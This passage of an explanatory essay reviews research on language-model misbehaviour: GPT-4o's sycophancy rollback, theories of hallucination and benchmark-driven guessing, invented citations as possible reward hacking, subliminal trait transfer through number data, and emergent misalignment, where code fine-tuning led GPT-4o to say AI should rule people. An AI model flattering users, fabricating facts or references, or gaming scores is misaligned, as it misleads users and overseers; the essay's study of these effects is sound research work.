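OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, and ChatGPT returned to the earlier, more balanced version within about a day. The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the change, but not of which part was responsible, because OpenAI withdrew all the parts together. OpenAI calls its own explanation an "early assessment". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

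OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night before the rollback, and this change removed much of the harm. A new prompt can therefore suppress a habit that came from training, so fixing a behaviour by editing the prompt does not show that the old prompt caused it.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But the trial measured approval, as did the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. Tests can miss other habits for the same reason. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

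### Why models invent facts

Confident invention, usually called hallucination, is much more widespread than either of these habits. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation of hallucination does not depend on the transformer or even on predicting one word at a time.

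By contrast, a trigram model makes some errors because of its architecture. This older design predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its input is "out of" both times, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, whatever its training data. A modern model can use the whole sentence and avoids this mistake, but it still makes up birthdays, which this kind of limit doesn't explain.

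The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones, and use the model as a judge. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of true ones. Then:

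error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. The proof adds up two sources of error:

1. Suppose a fraction a of the false statements passes the threshold. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a of what the model writes.
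2. Suppose true statements below the threshold make up a share b of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about b of its own output also lies below the threshold. True statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.
3. The total is at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. On the half-and-half mixture, the judge is wrong (a + b)/2 of the time, so a + b is twice its error rate.

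A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of acceptable to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements, at least 19.5% of the birthday answers it writes will be wrong (twice 10%, minus 0.5%), less any miscalibration. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true. False beliefs in the text, such as people's memories of a seahorse emoji, can only add to the errors.

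Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it never saw. Kalai and colleagues show that its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the base model should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once estimates the chance that the next question concerns a fact that never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), contrasts these one-off facts with recurring patterns like grammar, which do not lead to unavoidable errors.

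A base model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then no longer match its training text. Post-training could teach it to give that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues say this has not happened because of how models are usually tested. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns no credit, guessing a birthday at random scores better on average, because the guess is right once in 365 times.

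"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test demands. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to abstain. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.5 points, so it does better to answer.

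The two halves of the argument have unequal support. The first is a proof about calibrated base models. The second shows that guessing raises scores on common tests, but doesn't show how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from training towards those tests. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai's co-author Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical".

Another criticism, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which led to the birthday result, counts anything that can occur in the training documents as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper avoids most of this problem by sorting statements directly into valid and false ones, though someone still has to decide which are which.

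### Invented citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested experimentally whether rewarding well-supported answers teaches models to invent references. This could happen because a made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it. It would be a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure.

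One study tested twelve open-weight models on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The twelve were the base versions of three models and their versions after successive stages of post-training. Overall, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Because the architecture stayed the same within each family, this very large increase points to training.

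He then changed only the prompt, keeping the weights fixed. Asking for citations sharply increased invention in the post-trained models and slightly reduced it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. To check whether longer answers simply contained more mistakes, he also tried a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations. Asking for citations still had an extra effect of 28.4 points in his corrected analysis and 12.6 in his preregistered one.

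Naboulsi predicted that if the reward had taught models to invent references, the increase would be greatest where invention was most tempting, but it was not. He concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because ordinary obedience also fits the results. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that supplies references on request will invent some when it can't produce real ones. Only changing the reward during training could separate the two explanations. Naboulsi also used a language model to look up each reference on the web. When its searches worked badly, it marked some real works as fake, so part of the data overstates the rate of invention.

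### A trait that passes through numbers

With goblins, a search of the training data found the word. Subliminal learning is a case where such a search would find nothing. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
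2. Throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the prompt about cats.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes answers "cat" far more often than it did before, although it has read only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues reported that the trait passed only between models that shared a starting point. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why this could matter. Let a + b determine which numbers it writes, and let b alone determine how much it likes cats. The common starting point is a = 1 and b = 1, and the teacher's liking for cats has moved b to 2, so its number score is 3. A student that starts from (1, 1) has a number score of 2. Training it to match the teacher's numbers raises both weights equally, to (1.5, 1.5), and its liking for cats rises from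 1 to 1.5 as a side effect. A student that starts from (4, 0) has to lower its number score, which takes it to (3.5, −0.5), so it likes cats less than before. The same data have opposite effects because the starting weights differ. (The real teacher gets its trait from a prompt instead of a change in its weights, so this is only an illustration.)

Nief and colleagues did not vary the starting point in their main experiments, but they found that the effect depends on many other factors. They trained the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction of the kind GlitchCleaner uses. The correction's rank, which is the width of its two thin matrices, limits how complicated the correction can be. With a teacher that favoured wolves, 1% of the student's answers mentioned wolves at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training all the weights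 instead removed the effect.

The system prompt mattered as much. The table shows how often the student, a Qwen model, mentioned wolves at rank 8 under different training and test prompts.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's usual prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
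| ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In every column, the student trained with the same prompt has the highest figure. Nief and colleagues then switched the correction on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of the effect for cats and eagles returned. When they switched it on everywhere except that word, little of the effect remained. This is good evidence of where the trait acts in these models.

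The title of Cloud and colleagues' paper claims more than they could test. They found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose, so nobody outside the company knows whether it used LoRA. Among open models, Qwen and Gemma showed the effect and Llama 3.1 did not. Given these experiments, finding no trace of a behaviour in the training text does not rule out training as the cause, particularly if another version of the same model wrote some of that text.

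### Models that swear when stuck

In November 2026 the analyst firm Vals reported that newer models swear more. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), 88 of 102 models never swore, while Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in more than 8% of its transcripts. The swearing appeared almost entirely in the models' reasoning, not in their answers. Runs with swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. According to Day.Az's *ИИ удивил исследователей неожиданной реакцией на сложные задачи*, Vals found swearing in 635 of more than 200,000 runs, and all 14 models responsible came out after 15 July 2026.

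The report's author, Connor Frank, summed up the behaviour as "Models swear when stuck". He does not fully understand the cause, but guesses that companies now train models on harder tasks, where models reach dead ends more often and repeat the language of frustrated people from their pretraining text. This explanation is plausible but untested. Developers might also have stopped penalising bad language in the reasoning, since users rarely see it.

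The success rates don't show that swearing harms a model's work, or even that being stuck causes the swearing. Suppose 42% of tasks are hard, with a 10% success rate, and the rest are easy, with a 60% success rate, making the overall rate 39%. If a model swore at random on hard tasks and never on easy ones, its swearing runs would succeed 10% of the time, close to the figure Vals found, even though the swearing was unrelated to how any particular run was going. This kind of confounding is a real concern here because MiMo swore most often on one kind of task, rebuilding programs.

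Comparing runs of the same model on the same task would remove that problem. To test whether failure causes the swearing, a researcher could take a run just before the first swear word, replace the last error message with a success message, and continue both versions many times. Testing Frank's guess about training requires earlier versions of a model that swears. Its developers could give the same tasks to versions saved before, during and after the training on hard problems, as OpenAI did when it counted goblins, to see when the swearing began. To find out whether the hard problems caused it, they would then have to train a copy without them.

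## What emergence explains and what it does not

People often call a behaviour emergent when neither the model's architecture nor its training gives an obvious reason for it. The word has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence before a claim of emergence explains anything.

### Jumps, wholes and surprises

Most AI researchers use the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The standard example, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats, is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

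Saying that an ability emerged at a certain model size explains something only if there is evidence that the jump in performance came from the model and not from the scoring method, and a reason why it came at that size. Without these, "addition emerged at 175 billion parameters" only describes the performance curve again.

An older meaning comes from physics. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Philip Anderson argued that each level of complexity has new properties that nobody can work out by extrapolating from a few particles. Krakauer and colleagues apply this to language models. They argue that emergence requires a new, shorter description of the system that "screens off" the details, so that knowing the lower-level quantities adds nothing once the higher-level ones are known. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without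 the position of any molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, but anyone who claims it has to name the higher-level quantities and show that they predict the model's behaviour.

In everyday use, "emergent" often just means surprising. Krakauer and colleagues note that some studies use the word for anything a model can do without explicit training, such as reasoning by analogy. But surprise depends on the observer, and a behaviour stops being surprising once somebody predicts it. It is more useful to ask why people expected something else. A chatbot's spelling mistakes, for example, surprise people because they overlook that the chatbot, unlike a person, reads text through a tokeniser.

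Abrupt improvement with size can refute an architectural explanation of a model's failure. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that the cause might be that it reads only from left to right, and proposed training a similar-sized model that reads in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so this design doesn't make the task impossible, though it may make it harder.

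### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose the right answer is 20 tokens long and the model earns a mark only if it gets every token right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

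| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, while the last column looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues put this into a formula for a model with N parameters and an answer of L tokens:

accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]ᴸ

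The constant c sets the scale, and α is negative, so the model's loss per token, (N/c)^α, falls smoothly as the model grows. A longer answer makes the rise in accuracy look steeper. A small test also makes the rise look more sudden, because a model that gets 1.2% of answers right, as in the first row, has a 31% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Multiple-choice questions can produce a jump in a different way, because a model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. If it gives the right option 24% and a wrong one 26%, it scores zero, but moving slightly more than one percentage point from the wrong option to the right one gives it full marks.

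Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how the ability is measured. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, all-or-nothing marking made the ability seem to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but added test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

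"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the cases appeared under one of two measures, exact match with the right answer or the multiple-choice grade. The paper also created jumps in image networks that had improved smoothly with size, by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error fell below a cutoff.

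This objection explains some jumps, but those jumps can still matter to users. Someone who needs a 20-token serial number copied exactly sees the result go from almost always wrong to usually right. Schaeffer and colleagues say that nothing in their paper rules out emergent abilities, but Schaeffer told Stanford HAI in an interview that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That claim goes beyond the experiments, which tested whether abilities appear abruptly. An ability that improves smoothly could still need a higher-level description.

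### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models gave to the right answers was improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because it did not explain the jumps on classification tasks or why the intermediate steps of a calculation suddenly become better than chance.

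Later studies looked for jumps with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the right option on two broad knowledge tests at many stages of training. This probability stayed flat until the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain value, and then rose. The result is evidence that the way answers are marked is not the only cause of the jumps, but it doesn't explain why the threshold lies where it does.

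*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tracked models as they learned to fill in missing words. At one point in training, their attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words. The change was still abrupt when the researchers measured how much attention the correct word received instead of whether it received the most.

Apparent jumps may also come from chance differences between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different random starting weights and then had to add longer numbers. Their results fell into two separate groups, even when the researchers scored each answer by a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token. Companies usually train only one model of each large size. If its success depends partly on luck, a jump between two sizes may show only that one run was luckier than the other.

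The choice of continuous measure also matters. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so a count of wrong digits treats them as equally good, though 22 is much closer to 21. A measure can therefore be smooth without showing progress towards the skill. The paper proposes a stricter definition of emergence, under which several tasks should improve sharply at the same time, as the model learns a structure they share, such as the grammar of a language.

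Before calling an ability emergent, researchers can also separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples, and look for a measure inside the model that changes before the visible jump, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. Removing the examples matters because some researchers attribute many supposedly new abilities to larger models being better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews this argument.

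### When a model learns its letters

Spelling is a good case for comparing emergence with architecture. A tokeniser hides the letters of a word, yet some models learn them suddenly. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Strawberry Problem*, using small transformers and 19 tasks. Seven tasks involved moving or replacing whole words, and 12 involved letters, such as removing every "r" or writing a sentence backwards. None required counting, and Uzan and Pinter found that the way a tokeniser splits a word only weakly predicts counting mistakes.

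The researchers invented the vocabularies so that only the link between tokens and letters could make the tasks hard. Every word was a random string of four, six or eight characters with its own token, and vocabularies ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. Each sentence had 16 words. The researchers trained the models for 750,000 steps and recorded the step at which accuracy on the letter tasks first passed 0.5%.

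They also built a version with a small extra component that lets each token attend to its own letters. The table gives the step at which performance on the letter tasks began to rise sharply for four-character words.

| Vocabulary | Parameters in main model | Ordinary model | With access to letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | After 750,000, if at all | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
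| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | After 750,000, if at all | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With the smaller vocabulary, an ordinary model needed about 15 times as many parameters to learn the letters as early as a 10-million-parameter model that had direct access to them. The component that provided this access had only about a million parameters. This controlled test of an architectural explanation supports the view that models learn letters late because the letters are hidden in their input. It also shows why the skill can seem to appear suddenly as models get larger or train longer, since ordinary models eventually learned the letters if they were large enough.

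Cosma and colleagues say the delay arises because text rarely gives the spelling of its own words. Writers don't mention that "red" contains an "e" because every reader knows it, so a model gets few clues about spelling.

To explain the suddenness, they use percolation, a theory of how scattered links join up into a network, which they take from Lubana and colleagues. It works like this:

1. Draw the tokens as dots on one side and the characters they can contain on the other.
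2. Each time the model learns that a token contains a character, draw a line between the two dots.
3. At first the lines form many small islands. Once there are enough of them, a few more lines join most of the islands into one large cluster.
4. The theory links this moment to the point at which the model's performance suddenly improves.

If the lines fall at random between 100 dots on one side and 100 on the other, the large cluster begins to form at about 100 lines, although 10,000 are possible. With 50 lines there are only small islands, and with 200 about 80% of the dots belong to one cluster. In general, the threshold is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. Cosma and colleagues therefore predict that the take-off step should grow in proportion to:

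√(|V| × k)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary and k is the number of characters per token. Doubling the vocabulary should delay the take-off by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In the table, the ordinary models' delay factors are close to this, at 1.44 with 45 million parameters and 1.36 with 150 million. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled the training curves by this formula, the curves for different vocabularies took off at about the same point.

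The fit supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. In ordinary language, links between things can help a model guess what it hasn't seen. For example, an animal that has fur probably also has legs. The words in this experiment were random strings, so learning the letters of one token gives no clue to the letters of another, and it is unclear what a model would gain when the clusters connect. The researchers also did not look for the clusters inside the model.

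Some of the suddenness may also come from the scoring, because the tasks require an exact match. A sentence of 16 four-letter words has 64 letters. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of the letters right would reverse only 4% of such sentences correctly, and one that got 99% right would reverse 53%. Cosma and colleagues defend exact-match scoring on the grounds that it correlates with more lenient measures. But the scoring can't explain why the ordinary models improved sharply later than those with access to letters, since both were tested the same way.

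### Bad behaviour from narrow training

Despite its name, emergent misalignment involves no threshold of model size. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and never warned the user. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should rule over people or giving dangerous advice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) includes this kind of spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour among the harmful emergent behaviours.

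Betley and colleagues ran a control in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. So the misbehaviour depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the code as well as on the flawed code itself.

At that stage, "emergent" meant mainly that the result was surprising and its mechanism unknown. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers partly explained the mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared a model's internal activity before and after the narrow training by breaking its vectors into features, as in the circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature that became more active after the training also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic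 persona" feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour.

These interventions suggest that the model already had a representation of a bad character from its pretraining text, and that training on insecure code strengthened that representation. This would explain why the effect was so broad, because the same character would also give bad advice about money or health. It doesn't fully explain why training strengthens a general character instead of teaching only the habit of writing insecure code. The architecture doesn't settle that question, since the same transformer could represent either.

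The word "persona" is a higher-level description of a pattern in the model's behaviour across many topics. The feature ties that pattern to something researchers can measure and change, so the explanation works at two levels.

### From one attention head to a bad answer

Some answers begin well and turn false or harmful partway through. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo try to derive this from a single attention head in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), and extend the idea in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026). In a simplified version of their argument, let P, G and B be vectors for the prompt, good content and bad content. The head averages the vectors of everything in the text so far, and the model writes whichever of G and B has the larger dot product with the average. Its output then joins the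 text and changes the next average.

With invented numbers, suppose P is (0.5, 1), G is (1, 0) and B is (1.1, −1), and that every vector gets the same attention weight.

- The prompt favours good content, because its dot product with G is 0.5 and with B is −0.45.
- Each good output adds 1 to the total for G but 1.1 to the total for B.
- After n good outputs the totals are 0.5 + n and −0.45 + 1.1n. The bad total is larger once n exceeds 9.5.

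The model therefore writes ten good pieces of content and then a bad one. Each bad output adds 1.1 to G's total and 2.21 to B's, so it never recovers. The general formula for the tipping point is:

n* = P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)

The shift occurs only if the prompt favours G and G matches B better than it matches itself. If G matches itself better, the good output reinforces itself and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) predicts no shift. In this simplified version, the second condition can hold only if B is a longer vector than G, because no vector of the same length matches G better than G itself.

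The derivation is valid for the head it describes, but it is unclear how well it describes a chatbot. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) leaves out positional encoding, so word order has no effect. It also replaces the learned matrices with identity matrices and uses one effective head per layer. Someone also has to choose which vectors represent good and bad content, although an actual answer can go wrong in many ways.

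Johnson and Huo offer three kinds of evidence that the simple picture holds in full models. The differences between the competing dot products grow up to 617-fold from the first layer to the second-to-last, which suggests that later layers amplify the competition instead of hiding it. *Fusion-fission forecasts* reports that a full transformer block moves the tipping point by only about one step. Across six models, the formula correctly predicted the type of output shift in 94% of the unambiguous cases, with no adjustable parameters.

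The 94% in the earlier preprint *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) stands for 15 of 16 cases and leaves out two that lay near the boundary. This result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%, and including the two excluded cases could lower the score to 83%. The preprint's statistical test compares the result with coin-flipping, which a rule that always predicted the most common outcome might also beat. The formula also had to predict only the type of shift, for example whether it comes at once or later, which is easier than predicting the exact step.

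The preprint adds that the shift comes sooner when a conversation's content resembles the bad output and later when it points away from it. But many theories predict this, including the simple idea that language models continue in the style of what they have read. A better test would use cases where the formula and that idea make different predictions. The formula predicts that some entirely good text makes a bad turn more likely as it gets longer. A researcher could look for such text in an open model, then alter the good content's vector until the formula predicts no shift. If the model still shifts at the same point, the formula is wrong about the cause.

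Johnson and Huo fairly compare their picture to a paper plane, which can't capture all the details of modern aviation. The formula is a possible mechanism for drift in models of up to 12 billion parameters, and it is specific enough that a test could disprove it. It doesn't yet justify telling a user that a particular chatbot's answer went wrong because it passed a tipping point.

### Does some behaviour always need a higher-level description?

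Nobody disputes that a language model's output follows from its parts. Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss-120b and enough time could calculate an answer by hand, but people disagree about whether that calculation would explain the answer.

One argument for higher-level descriptions is that they are easier to use. Krakauer and colleagues point out that engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics, because the details don't affect the result. Similarly, a list of billions of multiplications would predict a chatbot's flattery without explaining it, while "the reward favoured answers that users liked" gives a reason in one line. Even the more selective graphs from circuit tracing can grow too large to read, and Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers on the need for an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

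A second argument is that models with different weights can behave in the same way. For example, chatbots from several companies insisted that a seahorse emoji exists. A neuron-by-neuron account of one chatbot doesn't carry over to the others, but an account in terms of a false belief and a missing character does. If the models are alike only at that level, the explanation of their shared behaviour has to be at that level too.

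The main counterargument is that today's gaps in knowledge don't justify the word "always". GPT-3's trouble with word meanings looked like a limit of its design, but a larger model overcame it, and researchers found at least part of a mechanism for emergent misalignment within months. A behaviour may lack a known mechanism only because nobody has studied it enough.

There may also be no compact higher-level description to find. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish physical systems, in which many identical simple parts produce complex behaviour, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models belong to the second group, because training adjusts every weight separately to fit a vast amount of text. Such a system could succeed by storing a great many special cases. Their example is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves.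 Researchers found what looked like an internal picture of the board, but a later study described it as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb. They add that sudden improvement isn't enough to show emergence, because a program that works only when its last part is in place will also improve suddenly.

Berti and colleagues propose three questions that can settle individual cases: whether a simple internal quantity tracks the ability, whether changing that quantity changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows the quantity can predict the behaviour without the individual weights. They say that no one has asked these questions about most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues list.

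Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of the characters in a line passes the first two tests, since researchers found the count inside the model and moved the line break by replacing it. It only partly passes the third, because someone who knew only the count and the line width would not have expected "@@" to disrupt the prediction, and would have needed to look at the attention heads to see why it did.

This example suggests that the two sides don't have to choose between higher-level descriptions and mechanisms. The character count is a higher-level description that researchers found by examining the mechanism. It predicts most line breaks without the weights, and the mechanism explains the exceptions. Some behaviours may be impossible to understand without a higher-level vocabulary, but nobody has yet shown this for a particular behaviour, and a failure to find a mechanism can't show it.
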